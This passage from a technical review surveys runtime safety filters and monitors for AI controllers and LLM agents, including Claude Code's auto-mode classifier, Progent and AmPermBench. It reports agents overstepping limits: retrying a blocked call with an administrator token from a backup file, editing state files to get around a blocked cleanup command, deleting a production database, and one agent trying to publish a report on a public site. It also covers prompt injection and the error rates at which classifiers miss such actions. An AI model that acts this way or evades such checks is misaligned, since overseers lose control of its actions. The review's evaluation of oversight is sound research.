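A grid filter can use the same nearest-command rule with a simpler model if voltages settle quickly after each command. Suppose the voltage at one point is 1.04 times its rated value, the upper limit is 1.05, and each megawatt from a nearby battery raises the voltage by 0.004. If the AI requests 4 MW, the voltage would reach 1.056, so the filter sends 2.5 MW instead. A shield fits better for choices such as which lines to connect or which route traffic should take, because no command lies halfway between two routes. But twenty switches have about a million configurations, so the designer has to leave whatever doesn't affect safety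 out of the model.

### Predictive filters

A designer who uses a barrier function has to find a suitable h beforehand, which is difficult for a complicated machine with limited actuators. A predictive filter does more of the computation while the system runs. It simulates the AI's command for one time step, then searches for a sequence of further commands that would bring the system to a known safe condition without breaking a limit. If it finds one, it sends the AI's command and stores the sequence. If not, it searches for the command closest to the AI's from which such a sequence exists. If that search also fails, the filter can carry out the rest of the last sequence it stored.

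The car example shows how a predictive filter differs from a barrier function. Suppose the predictive filter makes one decision a second, and the AI requests an acceleration of 4 m/s². After one second the car would be 28 metres from the obstacle at 24 m/s, and it would need 48 metres to stop. The filter instead brakes at about 0.9 m/s², the smallest change that still leaves room to stop. The barrier function with α = 2 allowed the requested acceleration because its inequality applies only to the present instant and relies on the filter recalculating immediately.

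Searching through many sequences takes time, so some filters simulate only one prepared backup manoeuvre. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such filters under a common framework. One of them, the backup control barrier function, calculates h from the simulation, so it doesn't need a formula for h. However, this shrinks the safe set to the states from which that one manoeuvre can keep the system safe.

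### Flight tests on a jet and a quadrotor

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter of this kind on a modified F-16. They believe it was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. The backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary without changing its altitude. The filter repeatedly simulates this turn from the current state and sets h from the smallest margin along the way and from whether the aircraft completes the turn. It then blends two commands:

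command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh).

At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and λ is 1, so the backup has full control. As the margin grows, λ approaches zero and the pilot flies normally. The constant β determines how close to the edge the change occurs. Blending does not find the nearest safe command, but it requires far less computation for a model with eight variables.

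In September 2024, the aircraft flew 14 test scenarios at Edwards Air Force Base. The limits included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map, and a load on the pilot of between 0.2 and 4 g. A human pilot tried to break them. In one test, the pilot rolled hard towards the boundary for about 25 seconds, and the filter kept the aircraft flying parallel to it. In another, the aircraft approached the boundary and the floor at the same time, and the filter banked it away while pulling its nose up.

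The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the boundary, but the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues still report a 100% success rate. The overshoot was minor for most purposes, but an operator who treated 4 g as an absolute limit would count it as a failure. The filter also started to intervene fairly far above the floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the filter. A stronger response near the floor would reduce the bobbing but take more control from the pilot. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. The filter did not control airspeed, and its equations did not account for changes in airspeed.

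These flights are good evidence that the method can work on a fast machine with real sensors and actuators, but weaker evidence about AI controllers. Although an AI pilot can fly the aircraft, a human flew it in every test, and a neural network could change its commands much faster than a human hand. The first author heads a company that develops this technology. In earlier outdoor tests by the same group, the filter stopped a quadrotor flying at more than 100 km/h before it crossed a virtual wall, again with a human giving the commands. Engineers have also tried filters on road vehicles. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment with a lane-keeping filter.

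### When the model is wrong

As in the icy road example, a filter's proof fails when its model does not describe the real system. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², the car needs the full 50 metres to stop. With α = 0.5, a filter that still assumes 6 m/s² initially requires braking of only 3.5 m/s², and by the time it requires more, a collision is unavoidable. With α = 2, it lets the car accelerate. The grid filter has the same weakness. If each megawatt actually raises the voltage by 0.006, the 2.5 MW it permits will raise the voltage to 1.055.

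The jet's excess load came from such an error. Singletary and colleagues modeled the aircraft's response to a load command as a simple delay that never overshoots, so they expected that limiting the command would also limit the load. The real response was more complicated. They suggest either lowering the command limit or using a better model.

A robust model replaces each uncertain number with a range, and the system must be safe for every value in that range. For the car, an engineer might state that braking lies between 4 and 6 m/s² and calculate h using 4 m/s². The proof then holds on the wet road, but on a dry road the car starts full braking up to 16.7 metres earlier than necessary.

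When nobody knows the range, a designer can estimate it from data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues count how often each action leads to each outcome and calculate a confidence interval for its probability. If a robot has not slipped in 10 attempts, the simplest estimate of its slip probability is zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends to about 31%. After 100 attempts without a slip, the upper end falls to 3.6%. The shield assumes the worst probabilities in the intervals. In practice the intervals must be wider than in this example, because the designer wants all of them to contain the true probabilities at once.

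The group compared this robust shield with one based on the simplest estimates, using two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pac-Man game. They collected between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With small and moderate samples, the simpler shield often missed the required safety level. The robust shield met it but earned less reward, and in one version of Pac-Man the group could not build it from the smallest samples. As the data grew, the robust shield's reward approached that of a shield with perfect knowledge.

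The experiments are less convincing evidence of safety than the proof. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, with three training runs per setting, and a policy that fails in 5% of episodes would pass all 15 almost half the time. The method also needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. These samples came from a simulator, so an engineer who did the same for a real vehicle would get a guarantee that covers only the simulator.

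An adaptive shield instead collects its data during operation. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Their shield starts out cautious and updates its estimates as the agent gains experience. They ran each experiment 100 times in five simulated environments. With the standard settings, the shield was set to keep the risk at or below 5% over the next 100 steps. The trained agents were unsafe in 0% to 5% of episodes in four environments, but in 8.3% of episodes in the fifth, which simulates two aircraft avoiding each other.

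For the aircraft, updating the shield every 250 training episodes instead of every 2,000 raised the rate of unsafe episodes from 7.0% to 12.9%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent tends to find an imperfect route early and travel it often, which makes the shield's estimates for that route precise. The cautious shield then rates it as safer than a better route that the agent has hardly tried, and keeps the agent on the worse one. To reduce this problem, the group lets the agent ignore the shield and pick a random action 5% of the time during training. This is acceptable in a simulation, but a real vehicle would receive those random commands unfiltered.

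A shield can miss a risk if it doesn't look far enough ahead, even when its probabilities are accurate. One environment offers a choice between a safe road and a more rewarding one whose risk builds up over 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agents took the rewarding road, and 40.1% of their episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps, the rate fell to zero. In another environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, increasing the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%. It also cut the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2, so the agent became safer mostly by giving up the task.

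### Errors in sensing, force and timing

Even with an exact model, the filter can allow unsafe commands if it starts from the wrong state. If the car's sensor reports the obstacle 5 metres farther away than it is, the filter ensures only that the car can stop before the reported position, and the car could hit the real obstacle at up to 7.7 m/s. Subtracting the largest possible error from every reading, much as Or proposes for the warehouse robot, prevents this unless the sensor misses the obstacle completely.

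The filter's commands must also stay within what the actuators can deliver. For a single car and a fixed obstacle, the formula never demands more than full braking as long as the car starts in the safe set. Adding a second limit can remove that guarantee. For example, a vehicle following closely behind may limit the car's braking to 3 m/s² while the obstacle ahead requires at least 3.5, so no command satisfies both limits. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* addresses this problem with "recursively feasible" barrier functions, which ensure that an allowed command always leads to a state with another allowed command. Filters based on a backup manoeuvre get a similar property from the manoeuvre itself, provided that it respects the actuators' limits and satisfies every constraint at once.

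Finally, the filter has to finish its calculation in time. With α = 2, the barrier function allowed the car to accelerate at 4 m/s², which is safe only if the filter recalculates soon. If the next calculation comes a full second later, the car will be 20 metres short of the distance it needs to stop, and it will hit the obstacle at about 15 m/s even with full braking. The designer can prevent this by checking the whole interval between calculations, as a predictive filter does, or by adding a margin for the delay.

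Each margin makes the filter intervene earlier. At 20 m/s, a filter that allows for wet-road braking, a 5-metre sensor error and a 0.1-second delay would keep the car 57 metres from an obstacle instead of 33. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long, and the filter would brake each time. An engineer can shorten the gap somewhat by measuring the road's grip or the sensor's error more precisely, but the filter then depends on those measurements too.

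## Checking the actions of software agents

A software agent is a language model that acts by calling tools such as a command line or a cloud provider's interface. A safety filter for a car can calculate where each command leads because distance, speed and braking obey known equations, but no equation predicts the effect of deleting a folder. The same command is harmless if the folder holds temporary files and disastrous if it holds the only backup. As with a choice between two network routes, there is also no nearest safe command to substitute, so a filter for a software agent can usually only allow an action, block it or hold it for a person to review.

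To check an agent's actions, engineers compare them with written rules, restrict what the agent can reach, calculate the actions' effects where an exact model exists, or have other language models judge them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen limited what the agent could reach and 14 used written policies, but the survey counted none that relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now uses a model for this by default.

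### Rules at the tool call

A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as a recipient and an amount, so ordinary software can check it without interpreting the agent's reasoning. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such checks. Each rule specifies a triggering event, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, and if the recipient is not a family member, the software asks the user. Other responses stop the agent, run a preset action or tell the language model to reconsider. The last of these leaves the decision with the component that the rule is supposed to constrain.

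The team wrote rules for 25 kinds of risky program and gave a coding agent 30 requests for each kind. The agent tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% without two categories in which the programs did not contain the requested flaw, consistent with the "over 90%" in the paper's abstract. On inspection, 58 of the flagged programs were harmless. The team had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the test shows that the language can express rules for those risks, but not that an engineer would have foreseen them. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a few examples, they caught 87% of the risky code. In a separate test on a simulated household robot, handwritten rules stopped every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

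Fixed rules are awkward for an assistant whose tasks keep changing. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a set of rules for each task and blocks any action the rules do not allow. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting. A solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true at once, finds that the new rules would allow tool calls that the old ones did not, so the change must be approved before it takes effect. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model limits posting to that name. The solver confirms that this change only removes permissions, so it takes effect immediately.

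This arrangement protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the call fails because no rule allows sending mail. If the planted text also leads the model that writes the rules to add a permission, the solver still classifies the change as an expansion, so permissions can only shrink unless somebody approves the change.

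Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark. Shi and colleagues had set the system to accept every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so these results come from the rules alone. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer's workload is small.

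### Sandboxes and configuration verifiers

Rules are less reliable for a command line, where many different commands can have the same effect. In 2025, Anthropic warned in its documentation that Claude Code's command patterns matched only the beginning of a command and that an agent could bypass them. A sandbox avoids this problem by running the program in an environment where it cannot reach most files and networks, however the command is written. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records that Claude Code can write only to the folder where it started and the folders inside it.

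The operating system's kernel can enforce a similar limit on individual functions. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), each agent runs in its own compartment, and the kernel blocks calls to any function that the compartment was not granted, even if an attacker controls the agent completely. The experimenters granted the functions that each task's reference solution used. Someone setting up a new task has no reference solution, so they would have to guess which functions to grant and would probably grant more than the agent needs.

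A sandbox offers little protection if it gives an agent too much access. Wang, Li and Tian attribute the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that allowed write access to production during development work. Tighter restrictions interfere with the agent's work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because each new capability must be configured and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Even when the sandbox's limits are well chosen, the agent can still ruin anything inside it, such as a day's unsaved work in the project folder.

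Engineers can still calculate the effects of a network configuration, because routers and firewalls forward packets by exact rules. A configuration verifier works out from the proposed settings which packets could reach which machines. For example, the earlier rule keeps guest Wi-Fi traffic away from the server holding student records. Suppose guest addresses begin with 10.20 and the server is at 10.5.0.8. An agent trying to repair access to a printer proposes to let every address beginning with 10 reach every address beginning with 10.5. The verifier compares the packets this would allow with those the rule forbids, finds an overlap, and rejects the change before any device loads it. Because it compares whole ranges of addresses, it covers every packet without testing each one.

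This guarantee is close to that of a shield, and it also depends on an accurate model and a complete set of rules. The rules are called invariants here because every change must preserve them. If no invariant requires the dormitory to have internet access, the verifier will pass a change that cuts off that access.

Invariants are harder to write for cloud systems. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* gives a sample change that removes old backup files, on condition that at least one backup volume exists and the database is online. Both conditions would still hold after the deletion in the paper's motivating example, in which an agent misunderstands a folder named "active" and deletes a database's only usable backups. The volume would still exist without those files, and the database would still be online.

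### Votes among model reviewers

The paper therefore adds a panel of language models that judge what a change would mean. Each reviewer has a role, such as security auditor or backup specialist, and receives the proposed change, the evidence behind it and a read-only copy of the relevant system state. The reviewers cannot make changes. Each signs a vote that refers to one change and one version of the system's state, so nobody can reuse an approval for a different change or after the state has changed. A confident objection from a reviewer in a critical role vetoes the change.

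The size of the panel depends on a risk score between 0 and 1:

R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU).

R₀ is the largest of three numbers: the extent of the change multiplied by the privilege it needs, its irreversibility, and the sensitivity of the data (the last two scaled by constants). U measures how much information is missing, and η sets the weight this gets. If R₀ is 0.5, U is 0.4 and η is 1, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7. Because R₀ is the largest number rather than the average, an irreversible deletion scores high even if the data are not confidential. In the experiments, low-risk changes went to two reviewers, medium-risk changes to four and high-risk changes to seven.

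| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Static written rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several reviewers using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel's 0.3% rate of unsafe approvals is impressive, but it represents only about two approvals in 600 runs (120 unsafe scenarios, each run five times). The researchers generated the scenarios from templates and labelled them themselves. The comparisons also favour the panel. The single reviewer was the agent checking its own work, and the one-model panel used a compact model while the mixed panel could draw on two stronger ones. A fairer test removed only the requirement for diversity, which raised unsafe approvals to 6.9%. A typical decision took between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds, depending on the risk, which is acceptable for a firewall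 change but far too slow for steering a car.

### Claude Code's auto mode

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, so having a panel review each one would be expensive. Anthropic uses a single classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action. The classifier runs in auto mode, a setting that replaces most requests for the user's permission. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan. Auto mode is the best-documented example in wide use, because Anthropic has published its design and error rates and other researchers have tested it.

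Most actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, rules that deny an action or require the user's confirmation take effect before the classifier runs. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, skip the classifier, as do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later through version control. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Auto mode also sets aside any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, since such a rule would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

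The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could mislead it, or the results of earlier tool calls, which may contain planted instructions. As a result, it lacks context. For example, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. A separate probe scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

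The classifier works in two stages. A fast stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. Whatever it flags goes to a slower stage that reasons before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | False alarms on ordinary actions (10,000) | Misses on real overreaching actions (52) | Misses on synthetic data theft (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
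| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. A 17% miss rate is about nine of them, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast stage and to choose what the classifier receives, so the measured miss rate may be slightly too low. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change does not clearly authorise it to overwrite the shared history.

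Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked far more planted commands than 1,053 human testers did. It also describes an attempt to strengthen the classifier. Over two weeks, Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had withheld. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks together, misses fell from 12% to 7%.

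The result on the withheld attacks is good evidence that the improvement was general. It does not show that the 17% has fallen to 7%, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious, while the March cases involved overreach without malicious intent. More context about repositories may not help a classifier much if it misjudges what the user agreed to.

Anthropic has also added hard denials for actions such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A clear request from the user can override an ordinary block but not a hard denial, so a user who wants the action has to leave auto mode or run it personally. Hard denials prevent errors about whether the user consented, but the classifier can still misjudge whether an action belongs in the forbidden category. A fixed rule that denies a named tool avoids both kinds of error.

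### Why an independent test found many more misses

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

Only a small part of the difference from 17% comes from what each test counted. In AmPermBench, 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones.

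Ambiguity explains much more. A person had recognised each of Anthropic's 52 actions as going too far. In AmPermBench, the user's goal is clear but the permitted targets are not, and an answer key determines which actions are unauthorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The key permits deleting only the user's own files, although the request does not mention ownership. The classifier is counted as missing an unauthorised action if it lets the agent delete a colleague's files.

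Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured how much this matters. They ran the same tasks on newer versions of three coding agents and found that the checkers missed 54% of unauthorised actions in Anthropic's Claude Code, 93% in OpenAI's Codex and 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of any tool. When they added one sentence stating the permitted owner, component and environment, Claude Code's misses on the same actions fell from 67% to 8% and its false alarms from 42% to 2%. The 67% comes from a repeat of the original test, as the classifier's decisions vary from run to run. The other two products also improved greatly.

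AmPermBench therefore mainly measures whether a checker can guess an unstated limit, which no checker can do reliably. The test is still realistic, because people do write vague requests, and deleting a colleague's files does the same harm whether or not the request mentioned them. Its false-alarm rate is 31.9%, compared with Anthropic's 0.4%, because its authorised actions are deletions and cancellations that look just like the unauthorised ones, whereas ordinary coding consists mostly of obviously harmless actions.

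A better model does not solve this. When Yang and colleagues replaced each checker's model with a stronger one from the same company, misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused all 197 requests for a reasoned decision, and Claude Code blocks an action when the model refuses. In another set of tasks, the same replacement raised the number of authorised actions blocked from 23 to 134 out of 224.

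Their results also suggest a drawback to Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results from the checker. Across ten model settings, adding tool results did not help when the limits were unstated, but it cut misses from 9% to 2% when the request stated them. The effect was largest for cancelled jobs, where the command contains only an ID number and the owner's name appears in an earlier result. The team did not test the danger Anthropic wanted to avoid, which is instructions planted in the checker's input.

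The most effective change was the added sentence, which was applied before the checker ran. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with it, none proposed an unauthorised action. However, the researchers took each sentence from the answer key, so it was always complete and correct, whereas users would have to write their own.

### When harmful actions are rare

To estimate what share of alarms are real, an operator needs to know how often the agent attempts something harmful, as well as both error rates. Suppose 100 of an agent's 100,000 actions are harmful. With a 17% miss rate, the classifier blocks 83 of them and lets 17 through. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 safe actions, or about 400, so about one in six of its roughly 483 alarms is real. If only 10 of the 100,000 actions were harmful, about one alarm in 49 would be real with the same error rates.

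The same arithmetic shows why the second stage is needed. The fast stage alone would let only about 7 harmful actions pass, but it would raise nearly 8,500 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 92 would be real. The slower stage removes some 8,100 of the false alarms but lets about 10 more harmful actions through. Whether that is a good trade depends on what those 10 actions are. It probably is for a coding assistant that works on copies, but if an agent has access to a production database, one of the 10 could do enough damage to outweigh all the time saved. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

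False alarms are less disruptive here than in a car or an approval queue, because a blocked agent is told the reason and usually finds another way to do the work. If every alarm went to a person instead, about 400 of the 483 interruptions would be unnecessary.

### What rules and classifiers can guarantee after a denial

An agent that is allowed to continue after a block can also try again. Auto mode instructs it to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval, or stops if no user is present. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 safe actions on average to produce twenty blocks, so ordinary work should seldom reach that limit. But if each harmful attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time.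 Attempts at the same thing are not really independent, but the classifier's verdicts can change between attempts. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the default classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions.

A check based on a fixed rule gives the same result every time. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a coding agent called a forbidden function that would have erased a calendar's data. A gate outside the model blocked the call, and the agent tried again with other credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate blocked all seven attempts before they reached the simulated server. In 60 runs with neutral written instructions and no gate, agents crossed a forbidden boundary four times.

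The guarantee covers only what the rule describes. *NOMOS* (2026) translates written policies into gates of this kind and tests them on AgentDojo. In these tests, planted instructions could not make the agent send money to an unknown account, but some diverted payments to recipients the user already knew, which the gate allowed. In another case, the gate let the agent email the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, because the written policy did not forbid it.

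Tightening a rule blocks more legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a test in which an agent could pay only recipients on an approved list. The share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% because the list blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. The list also stopped seven calls that the attacker had prompted, but it prevented no successful attacks on this benchmark because both models tested had already resisted every attack without it.

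A classifier can make the exception that a list cannot, because it considers what the user asked for, but this makes it dependent on the user's words. *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every risky call tested when the instruction for the call was in the user's own message. A classifier can also block an action that nobody anticipated. Inside Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. A rule could have done the same only if somebody had thought to restrict that site.

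Neither method helps if the agent's new route avoids the check. In AmPermBench, when the usual command for cleaning up files was unavailable, agents often edited the files that record the system's state instead, which had much the same effect. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions in those tasks. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) found that permitted file operations inside the working folder still skipped the classifier in a later version. A designer can close this route by keeping such files outside the folder the agent may edit freely, so that changes to them have to pass the same check as the command.

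## Detecting when the AI is outside the conditions it was built for

Filters can miss errors that begin in the sensors or in perception, so engineers also use monitors. A monitor checks for signs that the AI controller has left its operating conditions or stopped working properly, so that a simpler system can take over. It can check the AI's inputs, its outputs, or the controlled system's behaviour. An input monitor can raise an alarm before the AI acts, but an unusual input may be harmless. Bad behaviour by the controlled system is better evidence of a problem, but it appears only after the problem has begun.

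### Watching the inputs

The simplest input monitor compares sensor readings with the written operating conditions. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against fixed ranges, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees. Engineers can verify rules like these, but each rule needs a sensor. The written conditions also required clear daylight, but the monitor had no weather data, so it could not have detected fog.

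A novelty monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data. The group measured the brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) of every training image. Their monitor rejects an image if any of these four values is extreme compared with the training images. Nobody has to list the bad conditions in advance, but the monitor cannot detect changes that the four values do not capture. When the group applied a medium frosted blur to the test images, the network's error rate rose from 20% to 39%, yet the monitor still rejected 19% of the images, the same share as before. With light random noise, it rejected nearly every image, although the network still handled 68% of them correctly. The group chose this method for its simplicity, and richer measurements might have detected the blur.

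*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) applied novelty detection to Pensieve, a learned program that chooses the picture quality for each four-second piece of a streamed video. The monitor calculates the average and spread of the last ten measurements of network speed, then passes a series of these pairs to a classifier that has learned a boundary around most of the training data. If three inputs in a row fall outside that boundary, the system reverts to a standard rule based on how much video is already in the buffer.

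### Watching the outputs

Many networks produce a confidence score with each answer, and a monitor can reject answers with low scores. This takes almost no extra computation, but networks often give high scores to wrong answers. Dario and colleagues instead recorded the values in the network's last internal layer each time it correctly detected a runway in the training data. They sorted these values into groups and drew a box around each group from its lowest and highest values. The monitor rejects a new detection if its values fall outside every box.

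Another method trains several copies of the AI that differ only in their random starting values, and raises an alarm when they disagree. Rotman and colleagues trained five copies of Pensieve and compared their choices. They also trained five networks to predict how well one copy would perform from its current situation, and compared those predictions. In both cases the monitor discards the two results furthest from the average and measures the disagreement among the other three.

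The group tested all three monitors on six sets of network conditions, two recorded and four synthetic. Pensieve beat the standard rule when the training and test conditions matched. In the 30 mismatched combinations, it usually did worse than the rule, and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random. Each monitor improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results in those combinations. The monitor that compared the copies' choices helped least, and with it Pensieve's average result was still worse than random. The group suspects that the copies had learned different but equally good strategies, so they disagreed even under familiar conditions and the group had to set the alarm threshold high.

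A second method that works differently is less likely to share the mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional algorithm looks for obstacles in LiDAR data (distances measured by laser) and overrides the car's learned perception if that has missed one. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

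where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The guarantee then covers a half-metre obstacle only within 30 metres. The car from the earlier braking example needs 33.3 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so it would have to stay below 19 m/s, and slower still to allow for reaction time.

This check detects whether an obstacle exists but doesn't identify it, and the earlier design can respond only with a full stop. The newer design first tells the AI which limit it broke and lets it plan again. It also lets the obstacle check use the AI's lane detection, which safety standards normally forbid. The paper justifies this on the grounds that neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output, although both use the same sensors.

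### Watching the controlled system

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, built monitors for a neural network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three conventional ways of estimating the aircraft's distance from the centreline. The first adds up GPS velocity, the second adds up measured accelerations, and the third uses ordinary image processing to detect the painted line. The system uses whichever estimate has the highest confidence, and orders the aircraft to slow down or halt if it is heading too far from the line. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates.

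The monitors also have errors. A constant velocity error of 0.1 m/s would put the GPS estimate 6 metres off after a minute, so the system resets the GPS estimate using the camera-based one. A separate monitor checks whether the images resemble the training data, and the system uses the result to decide when the aircraft can recover from a slowdown or halt.

Collins tested the design with deliberately poor networks. One was trained only on morning images and run at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. The monitors intervened both times. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later version for avoiding other aircraft, which also included a deliberately defective network. Neither presentation gives error rates, so the demonstrations show that the design can work, but not how often it would miss a problem or stop an aircraft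 unnecessarily.

In software, engineers can write the expected behaviour as a precise property and check it continuously, which is called runtime verification. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for learned components inside operating systems. A developer writes a rule, when to check it and how to respond, and software turns these into a monitor. The paper's example is LinnOS, a model that predicts which storage drives will respond slowly so that the system can send requests elsewhere. Once a second, the monitor checks how often the model has mistakenly sent a request to a slow drive, and switches the model off if the rate exceeds 5%. In a demonstration, average delays fell after the model was switched off. This rule is easy to check because the system can measure the true delay soon after each request. A landing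 aircraft has no correct answers against which to check a model's interpretation of its camera images.

Like any written rule, a property can miss some problems. One of the group's examples requires the average delay in fetching memory to stay below 2 milliseconds over ten seconds. If 999 fetches took 1 millisecond each and one took 500, the average would be 1.5 milliseconds and the monitor would raise no alarm. A separate limit on the longest delay would catch the slow fetch.

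The group presents its design partly as a response to weaknesses in *SOL*, Microsoft's 2022 framework for learning agents on cloud servers. SOL ties its checks to individual agents, which makes it hard to express a goal that several agents affect together. It is still one of the better-documented cases, because the experimenters measured the damage with and without the checks. SOL checks incoming data, the model's accuracy, the age of each prediction and the effect on the server. The table shows results for two agents, one that speeds up processors when a program would benefit and one that moves rarely used data to slower memory.

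| Fault or difficulty | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Model always chooses the highest speed, for a program that gains nothing from it | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| Prediction arrives 30 seconds late | 36% more power | 3% more power |
| 5% of readings are invalid | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| Memory use changes too abruptly for the model to learn | Target met 66% of the time | Target met 90% of the time |

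The memory agent benefits from checking both the server's behaviour and the model's accuracy. The behaviour check corrected sudden problems quickly, but when the model stayed inaccurate, it took several minutes to restore performance on its own. The accuracy check blocked the bad predictions before they took effect. To measure accuracy, the agent scans a random tenth of the memory regions at the highest rate and calculates how much activity the model's slower scans would have missed.

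These experiments used a single server, and the team chose faults that its checks were designed to catch. The broken model that always chose the highest speed performed well on a program that benefited from high speed, so the server's behaviour gave no sign of the fault. The fault would cause harm only when the workload changed.

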